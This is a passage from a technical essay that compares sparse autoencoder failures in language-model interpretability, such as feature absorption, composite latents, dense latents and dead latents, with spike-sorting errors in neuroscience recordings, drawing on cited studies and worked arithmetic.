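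Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below the threshold. Adding them all to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no close equivalent. The smallest SAE had therefore missed some features altogether, much as the experts in Pedreira and colleagues' study missed neurons.

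The remaining latents resembled latents in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in feature splitting. Others each resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them.

The second experiment tested this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, to reconstruct each decoder direction from about four meta-latents. One of the GPT-2 SAE's latents fires on mentions of rugby, and the descriptions of its meta-latents include sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

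The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. To check whether the decompositions made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, since the other four options were random and a meta-latent described as "sports" would usually be enough to identify a latent for rugby. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is stronger evidence that the decompositions made sense. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary latents and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

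### Different causes, and a limit they share

Clustering merges two neurons if their waveforms are similar, whether or not they fire together. A probe with more contacts can help by making the waveforms easier to tell apart. In the examples of hedging and in Till's argument, the SAE combined features because of how often they occurred together, even though their directions were perpendicular and therefore as easy to tell apart as possible. An SAE already receives the exact activations, so more varied text, in which the features occur separately, would help more than better measurement.

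Latents that fire on any one of several features look more like ordinary merges. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fired on "cookies" in both recipes and discussions of web browsers. Because the two uses share a word, their activations probably share a component too. One latent can then cover both, much as one template can cover two similar neurons.

Levinson tried to prevent such mixing by training a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalising any latent that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. The resulting SAE had separate latents for food and for browsers. In GPT-2 Large, the method reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised a score for the fit between latents and their written descriptions by 7.6%. It also increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%.

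One of Levinson's examples is less encouraging. The original SAE had one latent for "too", which the new SAE split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The original latent had a description score of 0.73, and the replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. If the model has a feature for the word itself, the original latent may have been better.

If two features always occur together, no amount of text can separate them. Suppose features 1 and 2 have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and always occur with the same strength $s$. For any vector $v$,

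$$s\,d_1 + s\,d_2 = s\,(d_1+v) + s\,(d_2-v)$$

The activations contain only the sum of the two directions, so infinitely many pairs of latents reconstruct them equally well. Researchers usually rely on sparsity to single out one solution, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes, but here sparsity favours a single latent along $d_1 + d_2$ over the correct pair.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAEs can recover the most common features under certain conditions. One condition in their basic theorem is that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. They compare an SAE to someone inventing a vocabulary who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word, "sidewalktree", is efficient until that person has to describe a tree standing alone.

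A sorter has the same limit. If two neurons always fired at the same moment, the probe would record only the sum of their waveforms, and the sorter would build one template for both. An experimenter could still show that they were two cells by injecting current into one to make it fire alone.

For a language model, a researcher could write unusual text in which only one of the features should occur. If no text separates them, the way later layers use them might. If later layers use $d_1$ for one purpose and $d_2$ for another, the model has two features in a meaningful sense. If every later calculation uses only the sum, it's hard to say why they should count as two.

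### When a composite latent is a merge

A latent that can be decomposed is not necessarily a merge. Spike sorters compress the waveforms of many neurons into combinations of a few shared shapes, but a template built from those shapes can still belong to one neuron. The decoder directions of an SAE could likewise share components because their meanings are related.

The Einstein latent is another example. Its components, "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", also describe Max Planck, so a model that knows different facts about the two men must represent something more specific. Some of that specific information may lie in the 45% of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained.

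Researchers disagree about how to treat such latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lists composition among the failures of SAEs, alongside splitting and absorption. Levinson concedes that a latent for Einstein may still be a good use of the dictionary. It would work for detecting mentions of Einstein but less well for steering, in which researchers strengthen a latent to change what the model writes, because any other concept mixed into the latent would get stronger too.

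Peng and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that some latents are basic and others are mixtures. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. One 4,096-latent SAE had a latent that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had separate latents for them. Peng and colleagues call the basic latents atoms and the mixtures molecules, and predict that molecules break up into atoms as SAEs grow.

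This seems to contradict Leask and colleagues, who found composite latents in a large SAE. The difference may be partly due to how many latents each SAE could use at once. That number stayed between 35 and 44 at every size in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, whereas Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. Peng and colleagues also found that the latent for words starting with "a" got worse and then better as SAE size increased, but the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest. A tight limit on active latents may therefore produce many of the composite ones.

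Even so, a direction that persists across SAE sizes isn't necessarily basic, because a latent for two features that nearly always occur together would persist too. Peng and colleagues also used the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a still larger SAE would divide them further.

A more direct test would be to replace the Einstein latent's direction with the sum of its meta-latents and ask the model about relativity. If the answers stayed the same, the latent was probably a combination of simpler features. If the answers started to confuse Einstein with other famous German scientists, dividing the latent into its meta-latents would lose information that the model uses.

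## Missed overlapping spikes and feature absorption

A unit can contain spikes from only one neuron and still miss many of that neuron's spikes. The missed spikes often coincide with a nearby neuron's spikes, because the two waveforms add up to a shape that the sorter fails to recognise. SAE latents also have non-random gaps in when they activate, and feature absorption is one cause.

### How two spikes become an unfamiliar shape

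Suppose neuron A's spikes have a height of 100 microvolts on one channel and 40 on the next, while its neighbour B's have heights of 40 and 100. If both fire at the same instant, the probe records 140 on each channel. When the spikes are plotted with one channel's height on each axis, A's and B's are about 85 microvolts apart, but the combined spike is about 108 from either. If noise scatters each height by 10 microvolts, the combined spike clearly belongs to neither cluster.

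Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings*, describe two ways a clustering method may mishandle the combined shape of two overlapping spikes. It may discard the shape as an outlier, which loses both spikes. Or it may put such shapes in a cluster of their own, so that the sorter reports a neuron that doesn't exist. The second spike can begin partway through the first, and each delay between them produces a different combined shape.

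Pillow and colleagues looked for the effects in recordings from a primate retina, where neighbouring cells often fire together. They plotted a cross-correlogram, which shows how often one cell fires at each moment before and after a spike from another. In one adjacent pair, one cell fired more often within about 5 milliseconds of the other's spikes, but its firing rate dropped sharply in the central millisecond or so. Many of the 338 adjacent pairs had a similar notch. Recordings from inside cells don't show it, and its width matches the time over which two waveforms overlap. The notch was also deeper when the second cell's waveform was larger. Pillow and colleagues conclude that the clustering method had missed the spikes that were closest to simultaneous. An analyst who took the notch to be real would wrongly think that these synchronised cells avoid firing at the same moment.

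### Subtracting one spike to find the other

Template matching can separate overlapping spikes without a template for every combination. In the example, subtracting A's template from the combined spike leaves 40 and 100, which is B's template.

Hall, Herzfeld and Lisberger, in *Evaluation and resolution of many challenges of neural spike sorting*, set out the steps for their own sorter, full binary pursuit, which builds on Pillow and colleagues' algorithm. For every template $T$ and every time $t$, the program calculates

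$$L(t,T) = \sum_s V(s)\,T(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s T(s)^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, and the sums cover the stretch of recording around $t$ on all channels. The result is half the amount by which subtracting the template would reduce the squared voltage. The program then runs the find-and-subtract loop described earlier, using the highest value to pick each spike and stopping when no value exceeds a threshold based on the noise.

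This search is greedy, meaning it commits to the best single spike before it considers pairs. Hall and colleagues show how this can go wrong by adding two noiseless templates at different delays and giving the program the correct templates to search with. When the spikes were far enough apart, the program found both. When B's spike followed A's by only 0.125 milliseconds, the sum looked like one extra-wide spike. The program placed B's template two samples away from its true time, because that removed the most voltage. The remainder resembled neither template, so the program missed A's spike. When B's spike came 0.325 milliseconds before A's, the program recorded a spike from B at nearly the time of A's.

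A third neuron can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose neuron C produces 120 microvolts on both channels. For the combined spike of A and B, $L$ is 13,800 for A's template and for B's, but 19,200 for C's. The program therefore records a spike from C, which leaves 20 microvolts on each channel, too little to match any template. It has missed two real spikes and recorded a false one, even though A and B together would have fitted the signal exactly.

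### Which overlaps sorters miss

In *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* (2022), Garcia, Buccino and Yger tested nine sorters (counting three versions of Kilosort separately) on simulated 30-minute recordings of 20 neurons around a 32-channel probe. They defined a collision as two neurons firing within 2 milliseconds of each other and calculated recall for the colliding spikes alone. They reported the results by the delay between the two spikes and by the cosine similarity of the two templates.

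Most of the sorters had an overall accuracy of around 0.95. Their templates closely matched the true ones, so clustering was probably not the main source of error. But recall fell as the delay between spikes got shorter and as the templates became more alike. Even when the templates were dissimilar, only Kilosort 1, Kilosort 2 and SpyKING CIRCUS reliably found spikes that were almost simultaneous. The two Kilosort versions still did well when the templates were similar, while SpyKING CIRCUS got slightly worse.

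HerdingSpikes and IronClust, which group spikes by density and have no procedure for separating overlaps, did worse overall. But Kilosort 3, Tridesclous, YASS and HDSort, which all use a form of template matching, also had trouble with near-simultaneous spikes, even from dissimilar neurons. Kilosort 3's developers had confirmed that its matching step was the same as in earlier versions, so its result surprised Garcia and colleagues, who suspect changes in preprocessing or clustering.

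Every sorter did very poorly when the two neurons' templates were nearly opposite, with one negative on channels where the other was positive. Overlapping spikes like these partly cancel, so their sum may be too small to detect.

Garcia and colleagues also raised the firing rate from 5 to 15 spikes a second and made the neurons fire together more often. Neither change much affected the recall of colliding spikes, except that YASS got worse at higher rates. The sorters still missed more spikes in total, because spikes collide more often when neurons fire faster.

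A sorter can miss overlapping spikes and still have a high overall accuracy. If two independent neurons each fire 5 times a second, about 2% of each neuron's spikes will collide with the other's, meaning they fall within 2 milliseconds of each other. A sorter could miss all of the first neuron's colliding spikes and still have a recall of 0.98 for that neuron, but the centre of the pair's cross-correlogram would be empty. In the simulations, the error in the cross-correlogram was over 50% at short delays for some sorters, including HDSort, HerdingSpikes and IronClust. Collisions are more common at higher firing rates. Hall and colleagues study the cerebellum and brainstem, where neurons can fire close to 100 times a second. At that rate, about a third of a neuron's spikes would collide with those of a single neighbour firing equally fast.

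These simulations were easier than real recordings in at least one respect, because each neuron's spikes varied only slightly in size. In the basic version, no neuron could fire twice within 4 milliseconds, which ruled out the fastest bursts.

### Overlaps during bursts in awake mice

Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, tested spike sorting in awake mice. They recorded simultaneously with a probe and a juxtacellular electrode, which sits against the outside of one cell and picks up its spikes. Almost all earlier accuracy tests had used simulations, anaesthetised animals or tissue removed from the body. Saccomano and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate how well sorters work in the awake brain.

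Missed spikes were especially common where a burst coincided with an overlap, probably because each makes the other harder to handle. Later spikes in a burst are smaller than the neuron's template, so subtracting the full template removes too much voltage and distorts what is left of the other neuron's spike.

Most of the missed spikes seem to have been detected, but the sorter had assigned them to other clusters that had low precision. Saccomano and colleagues found that merging could not cleanly recover them. For example, suppose a neuron fires 1,000 spikes, and its main unit contains 800 of them and nothing else. Another 150 are in a cluster with 350 spikes from other sources. Merging the two raises recall from 0.80 to 0.95, but precision falls from 1 to 0.73 and the agreement score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. This error is harder to repair than an ordinary burst split, in which both pieces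 come from one neuron and merging them restores the unit.

About half of the false positives probably came from overlaps that the sorter resolved wrongly, like the invented spike from neuron C. This estimate is an inference, because the second electrode shows when its own cell fired but not which neighbour produced a false spike. Still, the results suggest that overlaps both remove spikes from units and add wrong ones. These errors occur at particular times relative to other cells' spikes, so they can look like real connections between neurons.

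### The latent that misses "short"

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, equivalent to a spike-sorting accuracy of 0.68. When Chanin and colleagues gave the model a series of words starting with S, the latent fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

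The model could still identify the first letter of "short", and so could a simple classifier trained on the same layer's activations, so the activation contained that information. Chanin and colleagues looked for the latent that carried it. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for "starts with S". This is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of that direction as latent 6510 normally would.

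To find out whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off one latent at a time. Their prompt gave examples of words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". They measured the model's preference for the correct letter as

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the score that the model gives the correct letter and the sum covers the other 25 letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. As described earlier, the effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, so the model was relying on that direction.

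Anyone using latent 6510 to control the model would face the same gap. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the model often gave the new letter, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since switching off a latent does nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

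### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measure that a program can apply to any SAE. For each letter, the program first finds the main latent, or the group of latents if the feature has split. It then collects the words that the classifier recognises correctly but on which all of these latents are silent, taking a random sample of 200 if there are more. For each of these words, it estimates how much switching off each latent would affect the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

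- Its cosine similarity with the classifier's direction is above 0.025.
- Its effect is larger than the next latent's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the classifier recognises correctly. Suppose the classifier correctly recognises 1,000 words starting with S, the main latent fires on 850 of them, and 60 of the other 150 meet both conditions. The main latent misses 15% of the words, but the absorption rate is only 6% because it counts only the misses that can be traced to another specific latent.

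Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The measure is more likely to be too low than too high, because it ignores words on which several latents share the absorbed direction and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so switching off a latent on the word itself no longer changes the answer.

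Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs that allow fewer latents to fire at once. The rates varied widely from letter to letter but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs, including TopK SAEs, that they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The trend with sparsity matches a broader pattern in the letter latents, which tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents could fire at once, and low precision and high recall when many could. Allowing more latents to fire is therefore not a simple fix. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites results from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showing that too many active latents also produce directions that mix features.

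### Why the training loss rewards absorption

The four-feature experiment described earlier shows the same gap in data with known features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of examples, and its latent missed the 5% that also contained feature 1, so its precision was 1 and its recall 0.8. Its agreement score was also 0.8, which is the threshold for counting a spike sorter's unit as well detected. The latent's decoder direction was still correct. The latent for feature 1 fired on exactly the right examples, but its decoder direction mixed features 0 and 1.

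The first latent would therefore pass a check that compared only directions, and the second would pass one that compared only firing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 toy experiment by Bal in which the mismatch was more extreme. For 22 features, the learned directions matched the true ones with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Even in a well-trained dictionary, two of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a degraded one, as many as 17 never did. Absorption may not have been the cause, but the result shows that a correct direction is poor evidence of when a latent fires.

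Chanin and colleagues' proof explains why training leads to absorption. Call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child, and let $p$ and $c$ be their directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The number $\delta$ measures how far absorption has gone, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The weights are

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
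| Child | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

If only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires with strength 1 and the child latent is silent. If both are present, the parent latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the child latent with strength 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This is correct for every value of $\delta$, because the child latent adds exactly as much of the parent's direction as the parent latent stops adding. But the total firing strength falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the sparsity penalty falls too.

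The proof lets the child's decoder direction get longer as $\delta$ rises. SAE training often keeps decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty simply by lengthening every direction and shrinking every firing strength. With that restriction, the child latent has to fire with strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to produce the same output, and the total when both features are present becomes

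$$\mathcal{S}(\delta) = 1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The total is 2 without absorption and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, with complete absorption. Absorption lowers the penalty by 0.586 times the penalty weight $\lambda$ whenever the child is present. If the child is present in 5% of examples, the average reduction is about $0.029\lambda$. The total also falls at every step between the two extremes, so no barrier keeps gradual training from moving from the correct solution to the absorbed one.

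Even a tiny reduction in the sparsity penalty can cause absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the penalty weight was 0.00003, so absorption lowered the loss by less than one millionth per example. That was enough because both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, and nothing else in the loss favours the correct one.

Till's argument about pairs of features uses the same arithmetic, but in that case the SAE had to drop a rare feature to make room for the pair. With a parent and child, the SAE loses nothing, because the child never occurs without the parent and so no example requires a latent that represents only the child.

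TopK SAEs have no penalty on firing strength, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too. They used artificial data with 12 features, in which the parent was present in 40% of examples, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all examples. The SAE could use an average of two latents per example. Representing every feature separately would take 2.14 on average, which is over the limit. Absorption saves one latent in the 24% of examples that contain the child, which reduces the average to 1.90. The SAE can then reconstruct more of the data within its limit.

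Absorption is often incomplete when the parent feature varies in strength or the child sometimes occurs without it. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary. The combined latent adds the two features in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent has to correct the result. When both features had a strength of 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. In a further test, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, and the parent latent kept most of its strength, firing at 0.67 when both were present. A researcher who only counts whether a latent fires would miss these weaker forms of absorption.

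### What the two gaps have in common

Both errors distort the apparent relationships between cells or features much more than they reduce overall recall. In the four-feature experiment, the parent feature is present in every example that contains the child, but the two latents never fire together. Someone who studied only the latents would conclude that the features are mutually exclusive, when the child implies the parent. If the parent latent had missed 20% of its cases at random, it would still have fired on about 80% of the examples with the child. The notch in the retinal recordings is the same kind of error, because it makes synchronised cells seem to rarely fire together.

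The closest match in spike sorting to an absorbing latent is a cluster made of one recurring overlap. Hall and colleagues' sorter checks for such clusters before template matching. For each cluster C, it finds the two other templates, A and B, whose sum at some delay is most similar to C's template. It removes C if noise would make C too hard to distinguish from that sum, and if A and B each have more than four times as many spikes as C. C's spikes stay in the recording, so template matching can later assign them to A and B.

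An SAE researcher could apply this rule by comparing each latent's direction with sums of other latents' directions, but it would miss the absorbing latent in the four-feature experiment. Hall and colleagues can recognise C as a sum because A and B also fire alone, so each has its own template. In the experiment, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so the SAE has equivalents of A and C but no latent with the child's direction alone, which would be the equivalent of B.

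Saccomano and colleagues' missed spikes were in clusters with low precision, whereas latent 1085 is a very precise detector of words starting with S, because it fires on variants of "short". Combining it with latent 6510 would raise recall and add hardly any errors. But latent 1085 covers only one word, so filling all the gaps might require finding many such latents, and most would raise the F1 score too little for the test for split features to detect them.

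### Why better data would not prevent absorption

Noise and similar waveforms make overlaps harder to resolve, but Hall and colleagues give an example in which a sorter fails without noise. It fails because its greedy search never tests the correct pair of spikes, which fits the signal perfectly. Absorption can occur even when the search works perfectly, because the absorbed solution has a lower loss than the correct one.

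The contrast is less sharp if the sorter also has a sparsity penalty, as Pillow and colleagues' does. Their objective adds a cost for each spike, based on how rarely the neuron fires. If $q$ is the probability of a spike in any one sample, the cost is

$$\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If a neuron fires 40 times a second and the recording has 20,000 samples a second, $q$ is 1/500 and the penalty is about 6.2 per spike.

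Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example all fire at this rate, and A and B fire together. Explaining the signal with A and B leaves no error, but the penalty for the two spikes is 12.4. Explaining it with C gives a penalty of 6.2 for one spike, plus an error of $400/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in microvolts. If $\sigma$ is 10, the total for C is 10.2, so the wrong answer has the lower total and the program will choose it even if it checks every combination. If $\sigma$ is 5, the total for C is 22.2, and the correct pair has the lower total.

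Less noise therefore helps the sorter, because the error left by the wrong explanation becomes larger relative to the noise. In a sparse autoencoder, cleaner data do not help distinguish the correct solution from the absorbed one. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, so any sparsity penalty, however small, determines which has the lower loss.

A sorter with a penalty per spike could also absorb one neuron into another if neuron B fired only when neuron A did, always with the same delay. One template for the combined spike would then fit as well as two templates and incur a smaller penalty, so A's unit would lose those spikes. This is unlikely to happen in the brain, because the delay between two cells' spikes varies, and a change of a fraction of a millisecond alters the combined shape. A word's spelling doesn't vary in this way, so "short" always starts with S.

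## Neurons without a unit, false units and dead latents

Missed overlaps and absorption leave gaps in a unit or latent that otherwise tracks its source. Sometimes a neuron has no unit at all, or a feature has no latent. A sorter can also report a unit that no single neuron produced, and an SAE can have latents that fire without tracking any one feature. Dead latents, which never fire, are a separate, less serious problem.

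### Most neurons near a probe have no unit

In *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, Laquitaine, Imbeni and colleagues (2025) tested sorters on a simulated circuit from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The simulated neurons were connected and varied in the ways real cells do. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes the larger model that contains this circuit, which has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses in total. Laquitaine and colleagues placed virtual copies of two probes, one a Neuropixels probe, in the tissue and simulated recordings with and without stimuli.

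The sorters isolated about 10% of the neurons within 50 micrometres of the probe. Whether they isolated a neuron depended partly on its firing rate, its layer, the type of synapse it forms and how far its spikes spread. These biases reduced the ability to distinguish the stimuli by nearly half, but having so few neurons did not by itself reduce it.

A biased sample can do more harm than a small one. Suppose 80 of 100 neurons are busy and respond equally to two stimuli, while the other 20 are quiet and each respond to only one. Only the quiet neurons help distinguish the stimuli, and a random sample of ten neurons has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of ten busy neurons includes none.

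Real recordings seem to miss quiet neurons. *On the Complexity of Resting State Spiking Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* notes that researchers often exclude units that fire rarely or barely stand out from the noise, which biases results towards active cells. *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons* describes a comparison by Siegle and colleagues of electrode recordings and calcium imaging, an optical method, in the visual cortex. The electrodes found a larger share of responsive neurons, while imaging found more selective ones. The differences largely disappeared when the researchers biased the imaging data towards highly active cells and used stricter sorting criteria.

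The 10% figure looks very different from the 80% to 90% of simulated neurons that Kilosort4 found in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024), but the two studies counted different sets of neurons. Pachitariu and colleagues took the waveforms of their 600 target neurons from units that had been easy to isolate in real recordings, and treated 600 smaller sources as background. Laquitaine and colleagues counted cells by their distance from the probe. A sorter can therefore find most of the neurons that stand out and still miss most of those present.

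Pachitariu and colleagues also argue that simulations built from the biophysics of cells produce unrealistic waveforms. They were criticising earlier simulations, but if the cortical model has the same flaw, its 10% figure may not hold in real tissue.

### Features without a latent

SAEs also tend to miss rare sources. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, so a shortage of latents could not explain any failure. In the more realistic of their two datasets, some features were thousands of times as common as others.

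All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

The uneven frequencies of the features help explain how reconstruction could be so good. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half account for only 0.7%, so an SAE could miss that half and lose very little accuracy.

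Whether an SAE recovers a feature depends on the SAE's type as well as the feature's frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

Neuroscientists can use the density of neurons in the tissue to estimate how many cells they have missed, but nobody has a similar estimate for the features of a language model.

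### How noise and leftovers become false units

Noise can produce false spikes if the detection threshold is too low. If the noise on a Neuropixels probe were Gaussian and independent from sample to sample, it would cross a threshold of five standard deviations about once every two minutes on each channel. At four standard deviations, it would do so about once a second, which is as often as some neurons fire.

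Template subtraction creates another kind of false spike, because individual spikes differ in size from the template. Suppose a neuron's template is 200 microvolts high and its spike heights have a standard deviation of 12.5%, as in the paired Neuropixels recordings described earlier. Subtracting the template from a spike two standard deviations above average leaves 50 microvolts. That is close to the size of a real spike from a cell 50 micrometres away, so another template may match it.

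*Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques* reports that Kilosort occasionally fits a template to such leftovers and counts one spike twice. Two neighbouring units can then appear to fire in perfect synchrony. The researchers removed spikes that occurred within 0.5 milliseconds of each other and peaked on the same channels. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* used a window of 0.167 milliseconds and removed the spikes of the smaller template. Either rule can also delete real spikes that coincide, which would create the same false notch that Pillow and colleagues found.

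Similar leftovers could also become a unit of their own. Kilosort2 and Kilosort2.5 looked for new templates in the residual, which can reveal neurons that the first templates missed but may also turn leftovers into templates. Kilosort4 has no such step. It uses templates to find spikes, then discards the templates and clusters the spikes again after removing the estimated contribution of overlapping spikes. Pachitariu and colleagues found that, without this removal, overlaps surrounded each cluster with a pattern of points that could easily be mistaken for other clusters.

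In simulations with drift by Pachitariu and colleagues, sorters generally produced 50 to 100 units that looked like good neurons but were not close enough to any true neuron to count as a match. The researchers think these units were probably fragments of true neurons.

Researchers often remove suspicious units by hand. *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep*, for example, excluded units with small spikes or abnormal waveforms. This removes false units, but it can also discard real neurons that are far from the probe or have unusual spikes.

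### Latents that fire without tracking a feature

The closest parallel to a unit made of leftovers comes from the SAEs described earlier that pick latents by repeated subtraction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how much the features overlapped by varying the number of dimensions in their artificial activations. With more overlap, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but the subtracting SAEs reconstructed them better, even though their latents matched the true features less closely. Each subtraction probably leaves traces of many overlapping features, and a latent can reduce this remainder without matching any of them.

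On a real model, such latents may be hard to recognise. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some weights held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and did about as well at detecting concepts and editing the model's output. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a latent has the right direction. The latents in one version may still have been partly meaningful, because each decoder direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

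### The dispute over dense latents

Some latents fire so often that researchers have suspected they were artefacts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Since SAEs are supposed to describe each token with a few specific properties, a latent that fires on a third of tokens is hard to interpret.

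To find out whether training creates these latents, Sun and colleagues took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions that its dense latents covered from the activations. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones returned. The same happened with an SAE twice the size.

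Many dense latents also came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's firing strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. In spike sorting, this would count as one source split between two units, but here the SAE's design forces the split.

Sun and colleagues found plausible roles for several groups of dense latents. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others made the model more likely to write words starting with a particular letter. One pair affected how certain the model was about the next token, although the text on which it fired did not indicate this role.

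Another group of latents is harder to reconcile with the idea that a feature is one fixed property. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents while the model was writing and had another model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. For 11 of the pairs, the second model rated 2% to 5% of outputs unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may track whichever topic is active.

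The retraining experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but that need not be a feature. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that if activations share a large constant offset, a latent that points along it can fire on every input. Removing that direction would remove the latent too, even though the latent carries no information about the text. Similarly, electrical hum on a probe is a real voltage that no neuron produces. An offset cannot easily explain latents that track position, so Sun and colleagues' claim holds for some dense latents but perhaps not for all.

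### Why latents die

A latent that doesn't fire adds nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder gets no gradient from the main training loss. It may never fire because its input to the ReLU is always negative or, in a TopK SAE, because other latents always score higher.

Simon and colleagues trace many of these deaths to the same constant offset. If $w$ is a latent's encoder direction, $x$ is an activation and $\mu$ is the average activation, then at the start of training the latent's input is

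$$z = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no text can activate the latent. Let $\gamma$ be the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. For randomly chosen directions and 100,000 test inputs, the expected share of latents that start with permanently negative inputs is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

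where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is about 0.001% when $\gamma$ is 1, 20% when it is 5 and 39% when it is 15. It never exceeds half, because about half of random directions point towards the average.

In a TopK SAE, the latents best aligned with the average also keep the others from firing. For an SAE with 8,192 latents, of which 64 can fire at once, a similar formula predicts that 98% start out dead when $\gamma$ is 15. Simon and colleagues measured 98% at the start of training on AlphaFold3, a protein model with a $\gamma$ of about 15. After training, 72% were still dead, compared with almost none for GPT-2 under the same settings.

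Besides an offset, activations that vary in relatively few directions can cause dead latents, because latents that point in other directions have little variation to respond to. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found more dead latents in the parts of Llama-3.1-8B where activations vary this way.

### How researchers revive them

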